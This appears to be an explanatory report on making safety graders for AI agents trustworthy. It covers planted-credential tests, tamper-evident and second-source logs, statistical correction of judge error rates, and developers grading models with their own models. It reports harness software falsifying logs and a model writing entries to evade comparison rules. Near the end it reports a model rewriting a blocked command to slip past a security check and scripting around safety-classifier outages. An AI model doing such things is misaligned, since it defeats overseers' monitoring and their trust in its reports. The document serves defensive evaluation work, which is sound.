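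For that last job, NIST recommends reviewing transcripts with several language models and having people confirm what they find. Its staff began with models that flagged too much, then refined their instructions to remove false alarms. The models became more reliable when they saw each task's intended solution. NIST also suggests adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about and stating exactly the rules that the evaluators will enforce. For reviewing the grader's code, the BenchJack checklist recommends asking "what if the agent controlled this?" about every input.

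### V3AST-Bench: fixed code and planted secrets

V3AST-Bench, which pairs risky coding tasks with harmless counterparts, follows much of this design. Each run uses a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. A proxy on the host machine records every exchange with the model and keeps the developer's access keys out of the container.

Feng and colleagues plant fake credentials in the container and set up a service that records everything the agent sends it. If a fake credential appears in those records, the agent has leaked it, regardless of what it reported. A transcript often can't establish that a leak occurred. When an agent installs a package that secretly sends credentials elsewhere, the transcript may show only a successful installation.

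After the run, fixed code examines the files, the databases, the service's records and the behaviour of any program the agent wrote. No model takes part in the verdict. An agent can't pass by undoing the harm. On tasks about security settings, for example, the benchmark monitors the settings throughout the run, so an agent that weakens one fails even if it later restores it. Feng and colleagues compared verdicts with transcripts while building the tasks. When the two disagreed, they corrected how the code measured the outcome rather than adding rules about the transcript's wording.

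The separation is incomplete because the program that monitors the security settings runs inside the container, where the agent has full administrator rights. Feng and colleagues don't guarantee that the program would withstand interference. Moving it to the host would complete the separation, if the same settings can be monitored from there.

### Evidence-first grading

Fixed code can check whether an attachment matches a file in the register, but it can't always determine whether a sentence in an email reveals the substance of a merger plan. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for criteria that need judgement.

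One model, the investigator, searches the final state of the environment and the trace, the record of the agent's actions. It proposes factual claims and gives the exact location of the evidence for each. A separate component retrieves that evidence. Code checks claims about exact values, while another model judges claims that need interpretation and is shown only the claim and the cited passage. A final component accepts the investigator's verdict only if confirmed claims support it, and stores those claims with the verdict.

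In one example, an assistant had to update a spending report and replied that it had done so. The saved report gave the month's Amazon purchases as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The grader confirmed both numbers at their sources and marked the criterion that they should match as failed.

Sanayei and colleagues tested the method on 637 pairs of runs, in which one run had an injected fault and the other was clean. They compared it with several existing graders, including these two:

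| Grader | Evidence besides the agent's reply | Faults caught | Clean runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-first | Final state and trace | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | Final state and full trace | 74% | 7% |

The grader that read only the agent's reply failed clean runs more often than faulty ones, so its verdicts were worse than chance. Access to better evidence seems to matter more than checking claims. In a separate test, removing the trace lowered the evidence-first grader's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms) by 0.15. Removing the checks lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

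This grader sees the agent's final reply as something to check, although that seems to break the fourth step of the design. It needs the reply when a criterion asks whether the agent told the user the truth. The mail company only wants to know whether a file went out, so it can withhold the reply from its grader.

The results come from runs by a single model acting as a personal assistant. The researchers injected the faults themselves, so the study doesn't show how well the grader would do against an agent that had learned to fool it. If the grader runs out of budget, it marks the criterion as failed, whereas a safety harness should record the run as undecided. The grader also relies on the trace, so a false entry there could produce a wrong verdict with a valid receipt.

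### Asking for a proof in place of a verdict

The six steps protect a grader that must determine independently what happened. For some questions, the harness can instead require the system to prove its answer. This idea comes from program checkers, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989).

A program checker tests one answer at a time, without establishing that the program is correct in general. It receives an input *x* and a program *P*, and it may run *P* on other inputs. If *P* is correct on every input, the checker must accept the answer with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, where the user chooses *k*. If *P*'s answer on *x* is wrong, the checker must reject it with at least the same probability. Blum and Kannan also want the checker to take much less time than the program, so that it can't solve the problem again in the same way,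 with the same mistakes.

A certifying algorithm makes the checker's job easier by returning its answer with a witness, which is evidence that a simple program can use to confirm the answer. Suppose the mail company wants to divide five suppliers between two account managers so that neither manager handles two competitors. In graph theory, this is a two-colouring problem, where each supplier is a point, a line joins each pair of competitors, and joined points must have different colours. The competing pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A and D–E. A program answers that a division exists and, as its witness, assigns A, C and E to one manager and B and D to the other. The checker confirms that the suppliers in each of the five pairs have different managers.

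Then A and E also become competitors. The program now answers that no division exists and returns the cycle A–D–E–A as its witness. The checker confirms that all three pairs are on its list, that the cycle ends where it began, and that it has an odd number of steps. These checks are enough because the manager has to change at every step, so after three steps A would need a different manager from the one it started with. Every graph has either a two-colouring or an odd cycle, so a correct program can always supply one of the two.

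The checker takes a few lines of code. It works whichever model wrote the program, even if the program is full of errors or was written to deceive the company, because no wrong answer has a valid witness. But the checker and its copy of the list have to stay out of the program's reach. If the program supplied the list, it could leave out a pair of competitors, and the check would be self-attested.

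Blum and Kannan showed that a checker can ask further questions to test some answers that have no known short witness. Suppose a program says that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, the program can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue which one it came from, so the program can only guess, and it would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

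### What a system can't prove about itself

An agent can support some claims about its conduct with evidence that can be checked. If it says it filed a document, it can give the receipt number, and if it admits a leak, it can identify the message.

The agent has no such witness to prove that it leaked nothing. The graph program could prove that no division exists because this followed from a list the checker already had. But the information the harness had when the run began can't establish whether a file later left the company. The checker also can't repeat the original run with shuffled labels, and rerunning the agent shows only what it does the second time.

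*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two permitted messages and logs both. In the other, it also sends the price list but leaves that message out of its log. The logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both. A pass would be wrong in the second history and a fail would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs must answer "undecided". Signing the log doesn't change this, because the signatures are valid in both histories.

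A fail needs much less evidence. One authenticated message with the price list attached disproves the claim, even if every other record is missing. If the violation is an absence, however, the record has to be complete. For example, if the policy requires a manager's prior approval for each email, a missing approval proves a violation only if the approval log covers the whole period. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the log for the relevant hour had disappeared in a storage migration, so the email's status had to remain undecided.

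The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Models that confess to actions they didn't take violate the second assumption.

To support a claim that nothing leaked, the outside record has to cover every route out. If the agent also had a web browser, even a complete mail log would not show a file uploaded to a website. The company must either record each route or close it, and closing the routes that the task doesn't need is usually easier. The record must also show who acted. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the mail gateway listed four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log listed three. People may also have used the account, so nobody could tell who had sent the fourth. The mail company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account.

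Zhao and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify four things before seeing the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent doesn't leak" specifies none of these. The company could instead claim that in the 500 runs of a given week, the agent's account sent no file listed in version 12 of the register, according to the mail server's log. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging from December 2027 at the earliest, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

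### What hash chains add

A hash-chained log makes later changes visible. If *eᵢ* is an entry and *H* is a function that computes a digest, each entry is stored with

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁).

Changing an old log entry changes its digest and every digest after it. A party that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so someone else has to keep a recent digest for comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues store verdicts in this kind of chain. An outsider with the run's files can confirm that every finished step has a verdict, though this check doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

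A chain also can't show that the entries were true or complete when someone wrote them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds signatures and a timestamp from a trusted service to the record of a run. The timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time and so wasn't invented later, but the record could still have been false from the start.

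Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay*, using the software that runs an agent. This software calls the model, operates its tools and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to one such program and made the program falsify its own records as it wrote them. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 falsified records passed the hash chain's verification.

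Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program of this kind, accepts only one tool call at a time. In 19 of 28 runs, it rejected a reply from the model, usually because the reply contained several calls or an invalid one, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Careful reading often misses tampering. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, a majority vote of three human readers caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The best model caught 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

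### A second writer

*Hearsay* addresses this with a second record that the agent's software can't write to. A proxy logs everything that passes between the software and the model, and a monitor logs the processes that start and the files that change. A script then compares this outside record with the agent's own log to find events missing from the log and logged entries that have no match outside it and may be invented.

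This method exposed all 28 falsified records. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before any runs. The script found 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Its search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those records because SWE-agent had dropped calls. In these runs, the network blocked every route to the outside except the proxy, so the software couldn't bypass the second record.

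The researchers then gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to write entries that would evade them. The original script missed 35 of the model's 100 attempts, all of one type. After a one-line fix, the script caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format. Rules that worked on ordinary records therefore still needed testing against an adversary with access to them.

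Recording only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In another experiment, the software changed failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them, so the record of the model's traffic also contained the false results. The process monitor had separately recorded that the tests failed, which revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. However, the monitor records only whether a process succeeded, not what it printed, so neither record would reveal some changes to a run's final output.

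Whoever runs the second writer can still falsify its record. For this reason, Dai and colleagues also obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, which matched theirs exactly. For an outside audit, if another organisation runs the receiving mail server, the mail company could similarly ask that organisation for its record of the messages that arrived. None of the 16 agent frameworks in the study keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so a harness author will probably have to build the second record separately.

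### What attested execution adds

A verifier who doesn't control the machine can use remote attestation to check which grader ran on it. Special hardware produces a cryptographic proof which, according to *AI Identity* (2026), shows that the machine is running specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment. A customer could then confirm, without visiting the data centre, that the company used the published version of its grader. *NovaFabric* also mentions cryptographic proofs of evaluation results that keep the model's weights secret.

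Neither kind of proof shows that the grader was reliable or that its inputs were complete. The company could run its original line-counting script on attested hardware and publish a valid proof that the script found `false` in 471 of 500 records, even though the agent wrote all of those records itself.

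## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the safety figure

A grader that nobody can tamper with still makes mistakes. The mail company can estimate how often by comparing the grader's verdicts with reference labels on some runs. It can then use the error rates to correct the published leak rate, but only under conditions that are easy to violate.

Suppose the company has reworded its question to the agent, and the agent now admits 60% of its leaks instead of 40%, but still reports a leak in 2% of safe runs. Checking every attachment and message by hand would take too long, so the company wants to know what it can learn from this weak grader and a limited number of hand-checked runs.

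### How to validate a grader

1. Draw runs at random from those of the tested system itself, with the version, prompts and conversation format that the published figure will cover.
2. Label enough runs to include a good number of real violations, because safe runs carry no information about the catch rate.
3. Hide the grader's verdicts from the people who label the runs. Two people should label each run separately, and a third should settle disagreements.
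4. Leave out any run that helped anyone improve the grader.
5. Publish the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, with the counts behind them and an interval for each.

Results from Bhardwaj and colleagues show why the fourth rule matters. They tested their repaired checks on 209 deliberately spoiled pieces of work, and the checks accepted none. Taken at face value, this puts the false pass rate below 1.8%. But they had used the same collection of defects to guide the repairs. When they froze the checks and tested them on new types of defect, the checks accepted 23.3%.

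The estimated catch rate is more precise when the sample contains more violations. If the grader catches 6 of 10 leaks, the 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%. For 30 of 50 it runs from 46% to 72%, and for 120 of 200 from 53% to 67%. When 10% of runs contain a leak, a random sample needs about 500 runs to include 50 leaks.

Labelling a larger share of the runs the grader failed than of the runs it passed inflates the catch rate unless the results are weighted. Suppose the grader fails 39 of 500 runs, and 30 of those 39 contain a leak. The company labels all 39, plus a random 100 of the 461 passes, where it finds 4 more leaks. Without weighting, the grader appears to have caught 30 of 34 leaks, or 88%. But each labelled pass represents 4.61 passes, so the 4 missed leaks represent about 18, and the catch rate is about 30 out of 48, or 62%.

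Planting leaks is another shortcut, but planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones. A grader that catches 95% of obvious leaks and 45% of subtle ones catches 90% of all leaks when a tenth are subtle, and 70% when half are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can use separate error rates for different kinds of output, which helps if the company can sort its runs by kind.

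### HarnessRisk and the limits of agreement

Many evaluations report only how often the grader agrees with the reference labels. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark of 128 simulated jobs. In each job, an agent has a harmless task, but something it reads contains an attacker's instructions. GPT-5.4 judges whether the attack succeeded. To validate this judge, Bai and colleagues compared its verdicts on 360 runs, spread evenly over three agent programs and six phases of work, with those of fixed code that inspects the resulting files and simulated services. The two agreed on 89.7% of runs.

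They also reported Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Here *A* is the observed agreement, and *E* is the agreement expected if each grader failed as many runs as it actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. HarnessRisk's kappa was 0.77, so *E* was about 55%.

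The mail agent's original field had higher agreement (92.2%) than HarnessRisk's judge. But most mail runs were safe and the agent usually wrote `false`, so *E* was 85.4% and kappa was only 0.47. An agent that always wrote `false` would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa exposes a grader that gains its agreement from easy cases, but it treats misses and false alarms alike. The judge and the code disagreed on 37 of the 360 runs, and Bai and colleagues don't break these down. Both of the following imaginary judges fit the published figures:

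| | Judge that only misses attacks | Judge that only raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 137 | 100 |
| Successful attacks caught | 100 (73%) | 100 (100%) |
| Failed attacks | 223 | 260 |
| Failed attacks reported as successful | 0 | 37 (14.2%) |
| Agreement | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The benchmark's lowest published attack success rate is 12.6%, for the model GLM-5.2 in the agent program Nanobot. If the judge only misses attacks, and misses them equally often everywhere, the true rate is about 17%. If it only raises false alarms, all of the reported successes could be false.

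*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves the general result that a judge with agreement *r* can report a rate that is wrong by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. At 89.7% agreement, the error can be up to 10.3 percentage points either way, so agreement alone guarantees the right order for two systems only if their true rates differ by more than 20.6 points.

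HarnessRisk's validation is still better than most. The fixed code doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, and for two questions that needed more interpretation, people labelled 300 other runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels matched the judge's 84.3% of the time on whether the attack left a lasting change and 85.7% on whether the agent had pointed out the danger. The 360-run sample is less useful for checking same-family bias. GPT-5.4 also judged GPT-5.5, which ran in only one of the three agent programs, alongside five other models. If the sampled runs were spread evenly, only about 20 came from GPT-5.5.

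In each of the 128 jobs, fixed code can decide whether the attack succeeded, because Bai and colleagues required every harmful effect to be observable by code. For that question, a harness could publish the code's verdicts and drop the judge.

### Why passes look reliable when violations are rare

A company might instead report how often a pass turns out to be right. This figure depends heavily on how many runs were safe to begin with. In the terminal study by Luo and colleagues, agents' own checks caught 61.43% of wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of correct ones. A safety grader with the same rates would perform as follows:

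| Unsafe runs | Passes that are right | Passes that are right if the grader passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 99% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 50% |
| 68% | 52.4% | 32% |

For example, in 1,000 runs with 100 unsafe ones, the grader passes about 812 of the 900 safe runs and 39 of the unsafe ones, so 95.5% of its passes are right. The grader misses nearly two in five violations in every row. The conditions in the last row are close to those of the terminal study.

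Readers can therefore learn little about the grader from a claim that "95.5% of passes were correct" unless the violation rate is reported beside it. The figure also doesn't apply to a harder set of scenarios, where violations are more common.

### Recovering the true violation rate

Let π be the true violation rate, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate. The harness reports a violation when the grader catches a real one or fails a safe run, so the reported rate is

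*r* = π*c* + (1 − π)*a*.

If the mail agent leaks in 10% of runs, admits 60% of the leaks and falsely reports one in 2% of safe runs, the harness reports 6% + 1.8% = 7.8%. Solving the equation for π gives

π = (*r* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*) = (7.8% − 2%) / (60% − 2%) = 10%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges and adds confidence intervals that allow for errors in both the test and the measured error rates.

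The correction matters most in comparisons. Suppose a competitor's mail agent also leaks in 10% of runs, but an outside judge grades it, with a 90% catch rate and the same 2% false alarm rate. Its measured leak rate would be 9% + 1.8% = 10.8%. A customer who sees 7.8% and 10.8% would choose the agent that grades itself, although the two are equally unsafe. Correcting each figure with its own grader's error rates gives 10% for both.

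A weak grader can make a system look less safe than it is. If the grader catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, false alarms outnumber missed violations whenever the true violation rate is below about 4.8%. An agent that leaks in 1% of runs would have a reported rate of 2.6%. When the true rate is above 4.8%, the reported rate is too low. The reported difference between two systems is therefore only 58% of the true difference.

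The shrinkage factor is *c* − *a*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Because the formula divides by *J*, a smaller *J* magnifies the effect of any error in the reported rate on the corrected rate. When *J* is zero, the grader is equally likely to fail a safe run and an unsafe one, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the harness reports 1.5% and the false alarm rate is 2%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addressed this problem when correcting a model's verdicts on whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model had a catch rate of 61 out of 70 and a false alarm rate of 3 out of 94, or 3.2%, and the study set the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate fell below that. In a safety test, such a zero means that false alarms could explain every reported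 violation. The company should publish the upper end of the interval with it.

### Error rates borrowed from another system

The formula is only as good as the catch rate that goes into it. Suppose the company measured its agent's question on another system's runs, where it caught 90% of leaks. The corrected figure would be

(7.8% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 6.6%.

This is further from the true 10% than the uncorrected 7.8%, but it looks more trustworthy because someone has corrected it. The scenario is realistic because a grader can be far more lenient with its own output than with other systems', as Pombal and colleagues found when GPT-5 judged programs.

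*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison in which the judge ranked the less accurate model higher. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

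Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge's verdicts on Gemma contained too little information to correct because their *J* was near zero.

Fiedler recommends publishing each system's *J* and the difference between the values, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing isn't necessarily safe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

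These were tests of knowledge, and nobody has published the same comparison for safety verdicts. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject, though, so a company that compares two agents needs labelled runs from both, and new ones when either agent changes.

### When a test finds no violations

Suppose the company improves its agent, runs 300 new scenarios and detects no leak. If each run had a probability *d* of a detected leak, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *d*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *d* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate of *detected* leaks is at most about 1%.

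The grader catches only 60% of leaks, so the true rate could be as high as 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. False alarms don't weaken this bound, since they could only have added detections. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would need about 500 runs without a detection.

Even 1.7% is too optimistic if the 60% catch rate was estimated from 50 labelled leaks, because the true rate could then be as low as 46%. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally between the two kinds of uncertainty raises the bound to about 2.6%. The company also has to check that the improved agent didn't become better at hiding leaks from the grader, or worse at noticing them. Either would lower the catch rate and produce the same clean result.

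In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a fault detector on a simulated system and found no false detections among 20 healthy components, which they reported as an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting the 54 combinations of component and operating condition would have given a bound of 5.4%, but combinations that share a component aren't independent. They also didn't count any of the experiment's 3.5 million simulated episodes as separate observations.

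The mail company faces the same choice if its 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times. If the agent behaves the same way in every repeat of a scenario, the company has only 30 observations of how the agent handles a new scenario. The bound on detected leaks is then 9.5%, and the bound on true leaks is about 16%.

Some companies only need to know whether the violation rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical test for this. The test estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled set, then accounts for them to control the risk of wrongly concluding that the violation rate is below the limit.

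### Getting more from the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses labelled runs only to measure the grader's error rates. If those runs are a random sample, they also provide a direct estimate of how often the agent leaks, which the formula does not use.

Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's reported rate on the unlabelled runs and adds the average difference between the labels and the grader's verdicts on the labelled ones. Suppose the company has 500 randomly chosen labelled runs with 50 leaks (10%), and another 5,000 runs with only the grader's verdict. The grader reports a leak rate of 7.8% in both sets. It is 2.2 points too low on the labelled runs, so the method adds 2.2 points to the 7.8% for the unlabelled runs, giving a corrected rate of 10%.

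A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = rate in the labelled runs + λ × (grader's rate in the unlabelled runs − grader's rate in the labelled runs).

With a useless grader, λ is near zero and the estimate relies on the labels alone. With the mail agent's grader, the best value is about 0.66. Here are the results of four methods on the same data, with intervals from the usual large-sample approximation:

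| Method | Estimated leak rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | 7.8% | 7.1% to 8.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | 6.7% to 13.3% |
| The 500 labels alone | 10% | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| PPI++ | 10% | 7.9% to 12.1% |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true rate. More ungraded runs would narrow it further around the wrong value. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the labels alone, so here the company would have done better to ignore the grader than to use that formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs in question.

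That condition is essential. Suppose the company had chosen its labelled runs so that half contained a leak. The grader would flag 31% of them, 19 points below the true 50%, and basic prediction-powered inference would add those 19 points to 7.8%, giving 26.8%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%. Lee and colleagues point out that it requires only the catch rate and the false alarm rate to be the same in both sets, so the share of violations can differ.

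The best way to estimate a single rate is therefore to use PPI++ with a labelled random sample of the tested system's own runs. Rogan–Gladen suits a company that has to keep using an older labelled set in which violations occurred at a different rate, as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed.

Whichever method it uses, the company should publish enough for a reader to redo the calculation. For example, it could write that its grader reported leaks in 7.8% of 5,000 runs, and that in a random sample of 500 runs of the same version, the grader caught 30 of 50 leaks and wrongly reported leaks in 9 of the 450 safe runs. It could then give the corrected rate as 10%, with a 95% interval from 7.9% to 12.1%.

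### How many labels a judge can replace

Dorner and colleagues showed that if an unbiased correction treats the judge's verdicts as a black box, using the judge can reduce the number of labelled runs needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. This limit holds even with unlimited unlabelled runs.

For the mail agent, with leaks in 10% of runs and a false alarm rate of 2%, the limit depends on the catch rate. With the original field, which caught 40% of leaks, each hand label is worth at most 1.3 hand labels used alone. The limit rises to 1.7 at a catch rate of 60% and 3.6 at 90%. Even if the company graded a million runs with the 60% grader, it would learn less than it would by doubling the number of runs it labels by hand.

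Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge's agreement with the labels is no higher than the tested system's score. They had in mind new models that are better than their judges, but the proof also covers safety tests, where the score is the share of safe runs. If 98% of an agent's runs are safe, a judge with 97% agreement can at best halve the number of labels needed. To do better, a judge would need more than 98% agreement, and that threshold rises as the system gets safer.

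In their experiments on a knowledge test and a chatbot comparison, the possible gain stayed below two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Larger gains are also possible when judging is much easier than the task. This may be true for a mail judge that can compare attachments with the legal department's register, but not for a copy of the agent that reads only the agent's summary.

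### Modelling the graders' habits

A company with several graders and several systems can estimate their habits together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a method for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the model has this form:

log-odds of a fail = baseline + grader's strictness + system's tendency to fail + adjustment for this grader with this system.

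The last term measures favouritism. If the same-family judge is lenient towards the mail agent but not towards a competitor's agent, the adjustment for that pair is negative. The method gives a range of plausible values for every term, so a company with few labelled runs can see how uncertain its conclusion is. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the method also works for scores and counts of mistakes.

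The model can also show why graders disagree. In one simulated example, the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the automatic graders. This pushed the usual measure of agreement below zero, which could be mistaken for inconsistent grading. Agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's usual strictness. A constant difference like this is easier to correct than random errors. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how biased real judges are.

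Without a trusted grader in the data, we can't use the model to tell which grader is right. If one judge fails the mail agent less often than another, the first may be too lenient or the second too harsh. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found the same problem in judges that compare two answers. The usual correction estimates how much a judge favours, say, long answers, and subtracts that. But long answers may also be better, and the comparisons alone don't show how much of the preference is bias. In 48 sets of real judgments, every split between quality and bias fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The correction works only with outside information or a justified assumption that quality and length are nearly unrelated.

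### When people still have to label

Fixed code can supply reference labels when the violation leaves a definite trace, as it did for successful attacks in HarnessRisk. People are still needed to label violations that depend on meaning, such as an email that hints at a merger without naming it. A panel of models can't replace them, because model judges often make the same mistakes as each other.

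Human grading is also the better choice when the grader is too weak to be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure a judge's errors for the Rogan–Gladen correction or to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, direct estimation was more precise than the correction with any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough that the correction was more precise.

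By their formula, if a judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe runs, the correction beats direct labelling at a 50% violation rate only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time. At a 10% violation rate, the threshold rises to about 93%. PPI++ can be used with a less accurate judge because it can't do worse than the labels alone in large samples, but it still needs labels from the current system.

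None of these formulas corrects for errors in the labels. If the labellers overlook the same subtle leaks as the grader, the measured catch rate will be too high and the corrected leak rate too low. The mail company can reduce this risk by giving its labellers the server log, the register and enough time, and by having someone from the legal department settle their disagreements.

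## Developers who evaluate their models with their own models

The mail company buys its model from a developer that runs its own safety tests. Developers publish the results in system cards, long documents that describe what a new model can do and how it might cause harm. A buyer who relies on a card needs to know who or what graded the tests, since the grader was sometimes an earlier version of the same model.

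### Which models do the grading

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two sets of safeguards, identifies several of its graders:

| What Anthropic tested | Grader | Relation to the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions | Claude Mythos 5 | Its predecessor |
| Cheating during training | Claude Opus 4.8 | An older relative |
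| Resistance to attacks hidden in web pages | Fixed code in each test environment | None |

The simulated sessions are the broadest of these tests. An investigator model plays the user, makes up tools and their results, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived the user or bypassed an approval. Mythos 5 was the judge and one of the two investigators, and the other was a variant of Mythos 5 without the usual safety training. Anthropic included Mythos 5 among the models it compared, so Mythos 5 also judged its own sessions.

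Mythos 5, acting as the judge, scored Mythos 5.1 as better behaved overall than itself and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Leniency towards its own sessions can't explain that result, since it would have made Mythos 5 look better. But a comparison among Claude models can't reveal leniency that the judge applies equally to all of them. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

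Anthropic gives 95% intervals for these scores but no catch rate or false alarm rate for the judge. The intervals cover only the variation between sessions, not the judge's errors. Anthropic's staff also read hundreds of transcripts. Outsiders could learn much more about the judge from that reading if the company published how often its staff and the judge disagreed.

One of the training monitors looks for runs in which the model's final report contradicts what the model did. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's runs in a set of environments shared with earlier models. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, which keeps false alarms rare but leaves doubtful cases unflagged. If the monitor catches 40% of false reports and raises no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.45%.

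Anthropic tests its models for one kind of favouritism by asking them to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, with the same transcripts attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The test changes only the label, so it can miss leniency that a model shows towards its own family even when transcripts are unlabelled.

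Two older documents show how other developers have checked their graders. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had people check a model that graded factual claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more errors than the people did. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gives automated safety scores without naming the grading model. Google's staff reviewed the content the grader had flagged and found mostly false alarms or minor problems. Reviewing only flagged content can't reveal problems the grader missed.

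### When a model works on its own tests

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this work to influence its own tests.

Anthropic's later monitoring of its staff's work with Fable 5.1 suggests how this could happen without any plan to deceive. When a faulty security check blocked the model's commands, the model rewrote one so that the check wouldn't recognise it. During a safety classifier outage, a nearly final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages by running any command added to a text file. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found no long-running deception. But an agent that repaired a test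 harness in the same way might remove a check that was correctly failing its runs.

A developer can reduce this risk by treating the model's changes to a harness as work by the system under test. After each change, the developer can rerun the dummy subjects and regrade a stored set of labelled runs that the model can't edit.

Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's chapter on alignment and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate, but pointed out that it left out some known gaps in the tests and gave no details of two observations similar to a reported incident. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and considered them less concerning than the reported incident.

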